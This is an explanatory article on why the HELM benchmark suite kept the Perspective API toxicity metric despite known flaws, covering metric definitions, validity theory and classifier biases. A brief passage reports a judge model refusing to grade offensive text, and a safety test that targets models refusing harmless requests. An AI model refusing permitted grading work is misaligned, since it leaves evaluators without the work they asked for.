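# Keeping a flawed metric for the sake of comparison in large AI benchmark suites

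## Benchmark suites, metrics and the toxicity score

A benchmark is a standard test of an AI system. It consists of a fixed set of inputs and a rule that turns the system's outputs into a number. A benchmark suite is a collection of such tests. Its makers run them on many models under the same conditions and publish the results together so that readers can compare the models. Some suite makers continue to use scoring rules whose flaws they have described in print. The clearest case is the toxicity score in a suite that researchers at Stanford University released in November 2022. The score measures how often a language model (a program that takes in text and produces more text) writes something rude or abusive.

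Stanford researchers built HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) because published results for different models were rarely comparable. The 2022 paper of the same name, by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, reports that the average model in earlier work had results on only 17.9% of what became HELM's core tests. Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no tests in common in the papers that introduced them. Even results on the same test were not always comparable, because some teams trained their model on the task first while others only showed it a few examples in the prompt. Small changes in prompting could also move one model's accuracy on one test from 30% to 80%. The Stanford group therefore standardised the evaluation by running 30 models from 12 organisations themselves, with the same prompts for each, which raised the coverage to 96.0%.

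HELM tests each model on 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions, summarising news articles or judging whether a film review is favourable. It uses seven kinds of metric: accuracy, calibration (whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness to things like typing errors, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. HELM measures 98 of the 112 possible combinations of scenario and metric. It measures toxicity in 12 of the 16 scenarios. The other four are multiple-choice tests, where the model writes no text of its own to score.

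Earlier suites mostly had one main metric per test, usually accuracy, and left toxicity to specialised datasets. In *Language Models are Changing AI*, Bommasani, Liang and Lee argued for measuring all these properties in the situations where people would use the models. As a result, one toxicity metric now has to work on news summaries, search results and film reviews, and any flaw in it affects the toxicity scores for all of them.

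### From a sentence to a percentage

An illustration in the HELM paper shows how a model's toxicity is calculated. The model receives the opening of a sentence, "Karen Kopins Shaw is an American actress", and continues it with a clause about one of her horror films. A classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, gives the continuation a score between 0 and 1. If the score is 0.5 or more, the continuation counts as toxic. The researchers repeat this for every prompt and report the share of continuations that count as toxic. In the illustration, one of the three continuations does, so the model's toxicity is 1/3.

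Let *p(y)* be the classifier's score for a continuation *y*, and let *T(y)* be 1 if *p(y)* ≥ 0.5 and 0 otherwise. HELM's toxicity figure is the average of *T(y)* over all the continuations. The threshold discards information, because scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both count as 1, while a score of 0.49 counts as 0.

The continuation labelled toxic in the illustration is "son of an immigrant grocer", which completes a sentence about the father of the politician Caspar Weinberger. Few readers would object to it. The example is meant to explain the arithmetic, but it also shows how much the score depends on the classifier, because no later step in the calculation can correct a wrong classification.

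Two groups can follow this method and still get different scores. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, compared HELM's procedure with the older one it drew on and found several differences. The classifier scores both the whole text and separate stretches within it. The older procedure used the score for the whole text, while HELM used the score for the first stretch. HELM also counted identical toxic continuations only once but still divided by the total number of continuations, so a model that wrote the same toxic sentence five times out of five would score 1/5. Pozzobon and colleagues concluded that HELM's toxicity figures are not directly comparable with those in papers that kept closely to the older procedure.

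### The Perspective API

The classifier is the Perspective API (an API is an interface that lets one program use another, here over the internet). Jigsaw, a technology incubator inside Google's parent company Alphabet, launched it with Google on 23 February 2017. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is "likely to make you leave ...". To train the classifier, its makers asked people to rate internet comments from "Very toxic" to "Very healthy", and they had hundreds of thousands of labelled comments at launch.

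The score estimates how likely a reader is to see the text as toxic. Its makers did not design it to measure how toxic the text is, so people who use it that way are misinterpreting it. A mild insult that everyone recognises as an insult can score higher than a vicious remark in coded language that half of all readers would miss.

Jigsaw built Perspective for the comment sections of news sites. According to Google's launch post, *When computers learn to swear*, moderators at The New York Times were reviewing an average of 11,000 comments a day before publication, and the paper could open comments on only about 10% of its articles. Perspective was meant to help the moderators sort those comments. Publishers could also show commenters the likely effect of their words as they typed, or let readers sort a discussion by toxicity. Nieman Lab (2017), which covers the news industry, printed some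 of the makers' sample comments on climate change. Comments calling other people idiots scored high and "Climate changes naturally" scored low. Nieman Lab pointed out that the makers did not claim the tool measured accuracy.

In all of these uses, a person looks at the score and decides what to do about it, as the tool's makers intended. Conversation AI, the project behind the tool, advised on its research page against using it for automated moderation because "the models make too many errors". In a benchmark, the score goes straight into the result without a person judging it first.

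Jigsaw has since changed the model behind the score. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a multilingual successor to the original English model, trained partly on about 4.6 billion messages and comments, most of them from online forums. Its main output is still a single value from 0 to 1. Jigsaw said in Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that it would close the service on 31 December 2026 and would not help users move to a replacement.

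### RealToxicityPrompts

The Perspective API, a tool for newspaper comments, became a standard way to test language models for toxicity largely through one dataset, *RealToxicityPrompts*. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) wanted to know how easily a model produces toxic language when the preceding text is ordinary. Over the whole project they had at least 80 gigabytes of text to score, far too much for human readers, so they used the API, which they acknowledged was imperfect.

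RealToxicityPrompts takes its sentences from a large collection of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to. It uses the Perspective API to score sentences for toxicity and samples 25,000 from each of four bands: 0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75, and 0.75 to 1. Sampling equally from the bands was necessary because toxic text is rare, with only about 2% of the documents in the collection scoring 0.5 or more. Each of the 100,000 sentences is cut in half, and the first half becomes the prompt. Scoring the prompts on their own gave roughly 22,000 toxic prompts and 77,000 non-toxic ones.

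The researchers had each model continue each prompt 25 times, writing up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) each time. They reported the results for toxic and non-toxic prompts separately. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 48% of the non-toxic prompts, and the larger GPT-3 did so for 50%.

This design uses Perspective API scores to select sentences for the dataset, to decide which prompts count as toxic, and to rate the toxicity of the models' continuations. An error in the classifier can therefore affect both the choice of prompts and the models' scores.

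Many other researchers adopted the procedure, mostly to test methods for making models less toxic. HELM also includes it, using 1,000 of the prompts and five continuations for each. It is one of HELM's extra scenarios, which cover particular risks in more depth than the 16 core scenarios.

### Three summary figures

Once every continuation has a score, there are three common ways to boil the scores down to one number per model.

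- **Toxic fraction** is the share of all continuations that score 0.5 or more. This is HELM's main figure.
- **Expected maximum toxicity** takes the highest score among the continuations of each prompt and averages those maxima over the prompts. It describes the model's worst behaviour.
- **Toxicity probability** is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more.

Gehman and colleagues introduced expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability for their dataset. A toy example with two prompts and three continuations each shows how the three metrics work and how much their values can differ.

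| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on prompt 1 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 |
| Scores on prompt 2 | 0.05, 0.30, 0.45 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 |
| Toxic fraction | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Expected maximum toxicity | (0.70 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.575 | (0.60 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.35 |
| Toxicity probability | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/2 = 0.50 |

Model B's toxic fraction is three times model A's, but A has a clearly higher expected maximum toxicity, and the two have the same toxicity probability. This example assumes the classifier makes no mistakes, so even with perfect scores, which model is more toxic depends on the metric. Anyone who reports a ranking has therefore chosen which kind of toxicity to prioritize.

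*Aya Model* (2024), a paper on a multilingual language model, notes that two of the figures, expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability, also rise when researchers sample more continuations per prompt. Suppose that each continuation independently has a 2% chance of being toxic. The chance of at least one toxic continuation among *k* is then 1 − 0.98^*k*, which is about 10% for the five continuations that HELM samples and about 40% for the 25 in the original procedure. The toxic fraction would be around 2% in both cases.

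Researchers have not settled on one value of *k*. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), which extends the approach to many languages, uses ten continuations. The names of the metrics also vary. In *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (2025), the column headed "Tox. Prob." gives the share of all outputs that are toxic, which HELM calls the toxic fraction. Gehman and colleagues wrote in their paper that a text is toxic at 0.5 or more, but Pozzobon and colleagues found that the accompanying code requires a score above 0.5. This difference in threshold will seldom matter, but the other differences mean that toxicity figures from two papers may not be comparable. A suite with one fixed procedure is supposed to solve this problem.

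### What a score has to do

The construct is the property that researchers want to know about, and the metric is the rule that produces the number. Here the construct is toxicity, and the metric is the whole process that turns a model's continuations into a percentage. The distinction matters because "toxicity" is used for both. Liang and colleagues called toxicity "a complex construct" and used the term to cover hate speech, violent speech and abusive language, but conceded that they had not defined it more precisely. Jigsaw's definition concerns a comment that drives someone out of a discussion, whereas a model completing half a sentence from a web page is not taking part in a discussion.

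Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the construct for a given use. Because validity depends on the use, good evidence that Perspective helps moderators sort comments is not by itself evidence that it can rank language models.

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same score. It is easier to achieve than validity and is easily mistaken for it. A classifier that returned 0.8 for every text containing a swear word would be perfectly reliable but not a valid measure of toxicity, because it would give 0.8 to a friend's cheerful profanity and close to zero to a politely worded threat.

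Two scores are comparable to the extent that the difference between them reflects a difference in the construct and not in how it was measured. If one model has a toxic fraction of 0.10 and another of 0.05, the gap should come from what the models wrote, and not from the classifier giving higher scores to one model's style. Standardisation rules out differences in prompts, thresholds and numbers of continuations, but the same classifier, applied in the same way, may still measure toxicity more accurately in one model's text than in another's.

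HELM used the Perspective API to score every model despite the API's known limitations. This gave readers toxicity scores they could compare across models, which the field had mostly lacked. Without a common metric, each developer would go back to reporting whatever toxicity figure it likes. But a common metric is useful only if differences in scores reflect differences between the models. This raises the question of whether a suite should keep using a metric because every model has a score on it, even when the suite's developers know that it partly fails to capture toxicity.

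## What HELM's authors said about the toxicity metric they kept

Liang and colleagues explained their choice of toxicity metric in three parts of the HELM paper, where they introduced the metrics, listed what the suite lacks and discussed limitations. Their explanation makes most sense in light of the problem they were working on, which was patchy coverage. Raising coverage from 17.9% to 96.0% of the core scenarios took 4,939 runs (a run is one model on one scenario), about 17.4 million queries, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and roughly 19,500 hours of computing on graphics processors. They also wanted to measure harms in the same situations as accuracy, so that harms would not be "second-class citizens to accuracy". They therefore needed an inexpensive way to score toxicity wherever a model wrote text.

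### One procedure for every scenario

HELM's authors chose which properties to measure from the topics that AI conferences list, which range from accuracy to emotional intelligence. They kept the properties that an outsider could measure from a model's inputs and outputs, without knowing how its developer built it or what product would use it. Toxicity met this criterion. But the criterion only covers what access to the model a measurement requires, so a property could meet it even if every existing way of measuring that property was poor.

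They then needed a metric for each property, and wrote that "we prioritize scalability". A metric should work in as many scenarios as possible, so it could not depend on features specific to one. Most datasets, for example, had no information about the people who wrote the texts or appeared in them. To measure fairness, the authors therefore altered the texts by rule, for instance by replacing standard American English with African American English, and checked whether the model remained as accurate. They accepted that this might make the measurement less precise.

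HELM's authors said they had not defined toxicity more precisely partly because they needed to measure it in the same way across very different scenarios. They recognised that toxicity is easier to judge with more context and with clarity about who is judging, and that their evaluation had neither. In a footnote, they added that their account of toxicity could only be as good as their way of measuring it. In practice, HELM counts a text as toxic if the Perspective API flags it.

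This is a bigger concession than admitting that the API makes mistakes. Counting a classifier's mistakes requires first deciding which texts are toxic, and that may depend on the scenario. For example, a villain's threat might be fine in an answer about a novel but alarming in an answer to a search query.

Uniform coverage also meant that HELM reported toxicity figures for scenarios where the model's answers could hardly be toxic. The model is supposed to answer "Positive" or "Negative" in the film-review scenario, "True" or "False" in one that uses comments from news sites, and with the name of a category in another that includes sorting bank customers' questions. HELM found very little toxicity in the core scenarios, with a partial exception for questions about stories, and took this to be "a generally positive sign" about the risks of deploying the models. The low figures are surely due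 partly to scenarios that ask only for a label, which gives a model little chance to be toxic.

That conclusion also depends on the level of toxicity rather than on differences between models. If the API missed most toxic text, all 30 models would look less toxic than they are, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

### Why the Perspective API

Measuring toxicity uniformly requires a single classifier. HELM's authors chose the Perspective API because other researchers had examined it closely and its limitations were "well-acknowledged". They knew of newer detectors, including those at the top of public rankings for hate speech detection, but considered them "potentially better but largely unproven".

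The first half of that is easy to believe. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), a paper on the tool's closure, covers 241 papers that used or criticised it. Researchers mainly treated the API as a system to evaluate in 83 of them, and another 18 were critiques. (Some of these came out after HELM, so its authors had fewer to go on.)

But Liang and colleagues did not describe the limitations where they gave this reason. They cited other people's analyses, so readers have to look there to learn which kinds of text the API gets wrong. Later, when they introduced HELM's extra toxicity scenarios, they reminded readers of their "extensive caveats" about the API's validity, but the passage they referred to is more about how vague toxicity is than about the API's errors.

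HELM's authors were blunter in their list of what it lacks, where they wrote that "we resort to using the PerspectiveAPI in spite of its established flaws". They would have liked a method that reflects how different social groups and individuals see toxicity. Elsewhere they preferred the API, so they seem to have thought it was the best automated tool they had but still not good enough.

Human raters were the obvious alternative, and HELM used them for disinformation because no established automated test existed. The authors paid crowdworkers $15 an hour to judge, for example, whether a model's headline supported a false claim, with three people rating each text. To save time and money, they cut the number of models from 30 to six. Rating toxicity this way for all 30 models would have been far more expensive. With 12 scenarios and about 1,000 test items in each, the models would have produced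 roughly 360,000 texts, each needing three ratings.

So scale is a strong argument against having human raters score everything, but a much weaker one against having them check a sample. Checking a few hundred texts from each model would have given some idea of how often the API misjudged text written by language models, and whether it did so more often for some models than others. The authors left human judgements of toxicity to future work.

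HELM's authors published all the text the models had written, hoping researchers would use it to find out how far the conclusions depended on the toxicity classifier. In 2023, other researchers rescored HELM with a later version of the classifier's API.

### Comparison with earlier results

HELM's authors may have kept the Perspective API so that their toxicity figures could be compared with older ones. Many researchers had already used it, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* lists 61 papers, including HELM, that used it to evaluate language models. Scores from a different classifier would not have been comparable with those results.

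Liang and colleagues did not make this argument. They came closest in an appendix, where they justified the threshold of 0.5 by citing the API's documentation and "standard practice". They also mentioned that the API is "widely used in the toxicity literature", but they presented this use as the reason it had been analyzed and critiqued.

The argument would also have fitted badly with the rest of the paper. HELM ran all the models again because earlier results were mostly not comparable even with each other. It calculated toxicity differently from the older procedure, so its figures would not have been comparable with earlier ones anyway.

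They wanted to compare 30 models under the same conditions. Any automated classifier applied to every model would have allowed that. One of the newer detectors could have filled the same 12 cells of the table and produced a ranking just as easily. The need for comparison is therefore a reason to use a single classifier, but not a reason to prefer the Perspective API. The argument for the API in particular is that its limits are known.

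HELM accepted a flawed metric for the sake of a complete and uniform table. People who defend a flawed measure on grounds of comparability often want to protect a series of past results, but HELM had none of its own to protect. This limits how much it can show about the general question.

### What HELM left out for lack of validity

HELM's table of scenarios and metrics has 14 empty cells, some of which the authors could have filled. Eight are for bias and toxicity in the four multiple-choice scenarios, and six are for calibration, robustness and fairness in the two news summarisation scenarios. In the table's caption, the authors explained that they had left some cells empty because they were "concerned about the validity of the measurement", and gave robustness and fairness in summarisation as examples.

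HELM measures robustness by making small changes to the input, such as typing errors, and checking whether the model still gets the answer right. It measures fairness in a similar way, for instance by changing the gender of the people in a text. This is difficult in summarisation, where "right" means close to a summary that a person wrote for the original article. If the people in the article change, the reference summary has to change too, and there was no general rule for how to change it. A lower score might mean that the model had done worse, or only that the reference summary no longer fitted the article.

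In HELM, Liang and colleagues were stricter still about tests of social bias. They rejected the two older datasets that had been the main ones for measuring bias in language models, because a long critique of both by Blodgett and colleagues in 2021 had given evidence of "inadequate validity". They instead used BBQ, a newer set of questions that tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes. They acknowledged that BBQ might have some of the same problems, but expected it to be better.

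HELM appears to have applied different standards to bias and toxicity. It treated a published critique of the established bias tests as a reason to move to something newer, but treated published critiques of the established toxicity tool as part of the reason to keep it.

The best defence is that the authors were asking how much readers would learn from a score and whether anything better was available. Nobody could say what a correct summary of an altered article would look like, so scoring one might have meant very little. For bias, they had a replacement they had reason to trust more, because its questions resembled a realistic use of a model, its makers had based them on documented stereotypes, and crowdworkers had checked them. They had found no comparably tested replacement for the toxicity metric.

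The API's scores also seemed to carry some information. When the authors gave models toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, Yandex's YaLM wrote toxic text 15.7% of the time and several others did so at least 10% of the time. With non-toxic prompts, no model went above 3.4%. A meaningless score would not behave like that. (It is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the same API had sorted the prompts into toxic and non-toxic.)

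Leaving out toxicity would also have been a much bigger loss than leaving out a few summarisation cells. The suite would have gone from 98 filled cells to 86, or from 87.5% of the table to about 77%, and would have had no general measure of a harm that HELM's authors thought earlier suites had sidelined. Applying the same strictness to HELM's bias metrics, whose validity they said "has largely not been verified", would have removed another 12 cells.

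This policy is reasonable, but it is inferred, because HELM's authors did not set it out. They acknowledged that there was no unified standard for deciding whether a dataset was valid enough. They wrote that the quality of the whole suite depended on assuming that its datasets were valid. They also thought validity was especially important in a benchmark, because developers build models to score well on benchmarks.

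A policy of this kind also needs an estimate of how informative the score is about text that language models write, and HELM's authors had neither a precise definition of toxicity nor a check by human raters to base that estimate on. The immigrant grocer example gives little reason for confidence in the score, since correcting its one doubtful label would lower the model's toxicity from 1/3 to zero. But readers can't infer anything about the error rate from one example. The authors printed it without comment, so they presumably didn't choose it to show the API's weakness. They may have chosen it carelessly or even made up the label to show the arithmetic.

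On balance, the defence works for the empty cells in summarisation, where the problem was of a different kind. It is weaker for the contrast with bias, because there the authors were willing to risk using a newer test that they expected to be better. They could have taken a similar risk with toxicity, or run a second classifier on the same texts and published both sets of scores.

### What came after

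Stanford's later suites do not use the toxicity metric. In December 2023, *HELM Lite*, by Liang, Mai and colleagues, introduced a smaller and cheaper suite that covered only capabilities, such as answering medical questions, translating and solving mathematical problems. It gave reasons for most of the cuts. Robustness and fairness scores were dropped because they had tracked accuracy closely and so added little. Calibration was dropped because the probabilities needed to calculate it were no longer available for many newer models, and the search scenarios were dropped because they were very expensive to run.

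The team gave no such reason for toxicity or bias. It wrote only that safety would be covered by a new benchmark it was developing with a working group at MLCommons, an industry consortium. The old toxicity metric would still have worked on at least part of HELM Lite, which kept the questions about stories, the only core scenario where the team had found noticeable toxicity in the original suite. The team also still used other metrics it considered flawed. It wrote that the word-overlap scores it used to grade short answers "are imperfect but we believe are still meaningful".

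The Stanford group released its own safety suite in November 2024. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues ran 24 models on five tests covering violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. One is BBQ, the bias test that HELM adopted in 2022 on grounds of validity. The other four mostly measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. One of them also includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, to catch models that refuse too much.

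HELM Safety measures something other than toxicity. A polite explanation of how to make a bomb would do badly on it, but the Perspective API might not rate the answer as toxic, and an insulting refusal could get the opposite result. None of the original 30 models is among the 24 in HELM Safety either, so the published scores can't be used directly to convert one measure to the other.

The scoring method also changed. For the four tests other than BBQ, the score is the average of ratings from two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Kaiyom and colleagues chose automated judges partly for scale, as HELM's authors had done in 2022. But outside researchers had studied such judges far less than the Perspective API, and the team found problems with them straight away. In a trial on one model's answers to a set of harmful requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned a usable rating only 72.8% of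 the time, mostly because it refused to grade offensive text. GPT-4o returned usable ratings for every answer, and Llama 3.1 405B did so for 99.8%, failing on the rest because of formatting errors.

These figures measure how often a judge gave a rating, not how often the rating was right. Kaiyom and colleagues did not report how often their two judges agreed with human raters. Both judges were also among the 24 models evaluated, so each judge's ratings counted toward its own score. In 2022 the Stanford group had rejected newer toxicity detectors because it considered them largely unproven. By 2024 it relied on judges with a much shorter track record, for a purpose the Perspective API could not have served.

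HELM Safety kept growing for a while. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests*, a record of one of its tests, lists results for 81 models on 100 blunt requests about topics such as self-harm and illegal activity. It also marks the test as saturated, meaning that models now do too well on it for the scores to distinguish between them.

None of this amounts to a rejection of the toxicity metric. Kaiyom and colleagues moved on from the Perspective API without mentioning it. The group's software kept the metric, and contributors extended it to Chinese. Stanford CRFM's *Metrics*, the documentation from the Stanford centre that built HELM, describes a Chinese version that reuses most of the existing code and adds Chinese to the requests sent to the API. The centre's overview page for the software, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, still includes toxicity among its examples of what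 users can measure.

As far as the public record shows, the Stanford group simply moved on from the metric. It became interested in whether models help with harmful requests, and it built new suites around that question without going back to the old one. Private doubts about the API may have contributed, but the group published no such reason.

According to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained the HELM software since 1 June 2026, and the centre will add no new evaluations to its leaderboards. The policy warns that scenarios which depend on outside services may break. Once the Perspective API closes, the toxicity metric will have no service to score its texts. The volunteers still accept fixes for significant bugs but no new features, and a replacement classifier could arguably count as either.

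## What it means for a measure to have known limits

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) defended its toxicity metric partly on the grounds that the metric's limitations were well known. How much that concedes depends on what validity is, and Bandalos (2018) observed in *Validity* that measurement specialists have not all agreed on any definition.

Three American professional associations in education and psychology have adopted the definition that ties validity to evidence for a given use, which makes it the closest thing to an official one. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defended this definition as a consensus that people may reject if they admit they are doing so.

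### Two views of validity

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, rejected it in favour of a simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. A mercury thermometer is valid for temperature because heat makes mercury expand. Validity is then a property of the test, however its results are used. In a passage that Shepard quotes, Borsboom and colleagues accepted that calling a test valid in this sense does not mean claiming "reliability, predictive adequacy, or absence of bias".

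On the other view, validity applies to the conclusions people draw from scores. Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of what scores mean, which may change with the people tested and the setting. He described two main threats to it. A test may be too narrow and miss part of the construct, as when a toxicity classifier overlooks polite blackmail, or something irrelevant may raise or lower the score, as when a classifier reacts to every swear word.

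Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this view into a procedure. The tester writes out every inference between the raw responses and the final use, then checks each one. For HELM, the inferences would be roughly that the API's score for a text reflects how readers would see it, that the share of high scores reflects how often the model writes toxic text, and that a model with a lower share is safer to deploy. Kane stressed that evidence for an interpretation does not validate a use built on it, so even perfect agreement between the API and human readers would not show that a model with a lower share is safer to deploy.

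In *Valid for What?*, Larroulet Philippi (2020) tried to find a version of the causal definition that works without mentioning a purpose. If a valid test must respond to all variations in the attribute and to nothing else, no intelligence test is valid, because motivation and mood also affect the results. But if it is enough for some variation in the attribute to cause some variation in the results, almost anything is valid. Intelligence may slightly affect income, and income affects holidays, so a survey of leisure travel would be a valid measure of intelligence.

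Borsboom and colleagues deliberately separate validity from quality, so they could reply that the travel survey is valid but poor. Larroulet Philippi saw little use for a label that such a survey could earn, and thought it would confuse people, because critics who show that a test is biased would still have to call it valid. Shepard similarly objected that courts and the public have learned to take "valid" to mean "adequate for its purpose". In 1971 the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that used intelligence tests to choose employees for better jobs without evidence that the tests related to job performance. The court held that a test must measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

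Even if validity is a matter of degree, which of two measures is more valid still depends on the purpose. Larroulet Philippi's argument rests on sensitivity (the share of real cases that a test detects) and specificity (the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged). Imagine 1,000 comments, 20 of them toxic. Classifier A flags all 20, but also half of the 980 harmless ones. Classifier B flags ten of the toxic comments and nothing else. One standard measure of causal strength equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0.5 for both. Yet a moderator who must not miss any abuse needs A, while a site that deletes flagged comments automatically would do far less damage with B. A benchmark that reports the share of toxic text would get 51% from A and 1% from B, when the true share is 2%.

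"This metric has limits" therefore means different things on the two views. If validity is a property of the test, the metric may be valid despite its limits, which are defects in quality, as with a thermometer that reads a little high. The exception is a limit that casts doubt on whether the attribute being measured exists. If validity is a property of how the test is used, a limit marks where a conclusion stops being justified, and a list of flaws is incomplete unless it states which conclusions each flaw undermines.

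Larroulet Philippi's example of a depression questionnaire shows why this matters for comparison. The questionnaire may be good enough to show that depression is more common in one region than another. But it includes questions about sleep, so a sleeping pill could lower the score without touching the depression, and the same questionnaire would be a bad way to test that pill. (A language model trained to avoid swear words might pose a similar problem for a toxicity score.)

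The view that ties validity to use is more helpful for benchmarks, because HELM used a single score both to compare models and to judge how risky they were to deploy. Borsboom and colleagues were still right to separate what a test measures from what anyone knows about it. Larroulet Philippi also made that distinction, and thought Messick had blurred it. A classifier may work well or badly on texts nobody has checked. Its limits are facts about how it performs for a purpose, and they become known only when somebody tests it for that purpose.

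### An unclear target

*Bye Bye Perspective API* criticises the Perspective API, starting with its definition of toxicity. Jigsaw offered separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and other attributes, but defined each in one sentence and did not explain how they combine into toxicity or whether the list was complete. If "toxicity" is only a loose name for several different things, there may be no single attribute that causes the scores, which is a problem even on the view of Borsboom and colleagues.

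Jigsaw's definition also assumes that toxic comments drive people away. *Bye Bye Perspective API* cites an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there, and a study of Twitter in which toxic conversations attracted more replies. These findings count against the assumption, though not decisively, because a person can spend longer on a site overall and still leave the discussion where someone insulted them.

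The classifier's training labels do not match the published definition, which requires a comment to be rude or unreasonable and also likely to make someone leave a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* reports that the instructions to raters required only one of the two. A cheerful insult between friends could therefore meet the raters' standard without meeting the published one. Outsiders can't easily tell how many labels this affected, because Jigsaw did not document who the raters were or how it collected their judgements.

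Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, also objected to the labels because combining many raters' answers favours the majority. A remark that only a targeted minority would recognise as hostile ends up with a low score. A text that 30% of raters call toxic should still score higher than one that nobody does, but a suite with a threshold of 0.5 counts both as harmless.

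The API also scores each text without its context, including who is speaking, to whom, and what came before. A slur therefore gets much the same score whether the speaker is attacking someone, quoting it in protest, or reclaiming it as a member of the group it targets. HELM's procedure makes this worse by scoring a model's continuation separately from the prompt. "Should all go in the bin" is harmless after "last year's calendars" and vicious after the name of an ethnic group, but the API receives the same words both times.

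*Bye Bye Perspective API* also reports that the tool scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit the documentation did not mention. This limit would not affect the 20-token continuations in RealToxicityPrompts, but any abuse beyond that point in a long answer would go unscored.

### Swear words, identities and dialects

Much of the evidence suggests that the API relies heavily on particular words. Piedras and colleagues wrote 250 short test sentences, most hostile without being crude. One, an offer to keep someone's secret if the person obeys, scored only 0.116. At a threshold of 0.5, the API caught only 5% of the sentences that the three researchers themselves considered toxic, but it flagged all 18 harmless sentences that contained swear words, including exclamations of joy at getting a job.

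These results show that the errors are real, but they provide almost no evidence of how common the errors are. Piedras and colleagues designed the sentences to exploit the API's weaknesses, and for most of them they checked beforehand that the API scored them below 0.5. They acknowledged that a poor result was therefore unsurprising. The API did much better on 1,000 examples from an existing hate speech dataset. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that are hateful with the share of hateful texts that are flagged, was 0.48 out of 1, compared with 0.08 on their own sentences. GPT-3, given a few examples in its prompt, scored 0.52 on the existing dataset.

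Words for social groups can also raise the score. *Bye Bye Perspective API* notes that in Jigsaw's own early tests, which Dixon and colleagues published in 2018, harmless sentences like "I am a gay man" received high toxicity scores. Jigsaw later ran a public competition on the problem, which few commercial providers would have done. The API also flags text in African-American English too often. Sap and colleagues documented this kind of bias in toxicity detection in 2019, and other researchers found it in academic classifiers. Yet the API misses much indirectly worded hatred of marginalised groups.

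Gehman and colleagues knew about these biases when they built RealToxicityPrompts in 2020, and attributed them partly to the detectors' overreliance on swear words, slurs and other "bad" words. That is plausible, but nobody outside Jigsaw can fully trace the cause. Raters may have misjudged the dialect, their instructions may have been misleading, or the training comments may have been unrepresentative, and each problem would need a different fix.

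### German tweets and a Hindi insult

The best-measured single flaw is that German text gets inflated toxicity scores. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2024) examined about 2.7 million tweets that people in 11 European countries posted between 2018 and 2021. The median toxicity score was 0.075 in the German-speaking countries and about 0.023 in the others. To test whether German speakers were just ruder, the study also machine-translated tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English. The German tweets had a median score of 0.132 in the original and 0.012 in translation.

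When Nogara and colleagues also translated Italian tweets, the scores hardly moved. The typical difference between original and translation was −0.006 for Italian, compared with 0.085 for German, which makes it less likely that the German gap arose because machine translation softened the insults. Ten values, each given to eight decimal places, also made up more than a tenth of all the scores for tweets from German-speaking countries, which looks like a fault in the model rather than a feature of the tweets.

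All these medians are far below any threshold a moderator would use, so by themselves they do not show how many extra tweets the API would flag. In a separate estimate, Nogara and colleagues found that moderators relying on the API would remove about four times as many tweets in German as in English translation.

In Hindi, the Perspective API can err in the other direction, scoring abuse too low. *Bye Bye Perspective API* reports that it gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, an example taken from *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh et al., 2021). The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) also reports errors in Indian English. The API gave low scores to "presstitute", an insult for journalists, while "muslim" and "hindu" raised the score even in harmless text.

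However, one striking pair of scores is not an error rate. *HateCheckHIn* (2022), a set of tests for Hindi hate speech detectors, compared the API with two other models in December 2021. The API was the most accurate of the three on both hateful and non-hateful cases, though it may still have been poor at Hindi.

These language errors matter little to HELM, whose scenarios are mostly in English, but they could ruin a comparison between a model's answers in German and in Italian.

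### Neighbouring constructs

Researchers have often used the toxicity score to study something else, such as hate speech or political incivility. Hate speech attacks people for belonging to a group, whereas a toxic comment may be an ordinary insult. *Bye Bye Perspective API* reports that Gervais and colleagues tested the score in 2025 on tweets by members of the US Congress that human coders had marked as civil or uncivil. They tried every possible threshold, and the best F1 score was 0.33.

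*From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, a 2021 paper, describes a test closer to what a benchmark does. The researchers collected people's ratings of how civil three American news programmes were over one month, and then checked whether the API's scores could tell the programmes apart. People saw significant differences between the programmes, but the API's scores did not reliably distinguish them and were especially noisy for speech between civil and borderline civil. Using the same tool on all three programmes did not make the comparison reliable.

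HELM used "toxicity" to cover hate speech, violent speech and abuse. It would be unfair to hold Jigsaw responsible for every such use, since a score that fails on incivility may still work for rudeness. But a suite that defines toxicity more broadly needs evidence that the score measures the broader concept.

### Evidence in the API's favour

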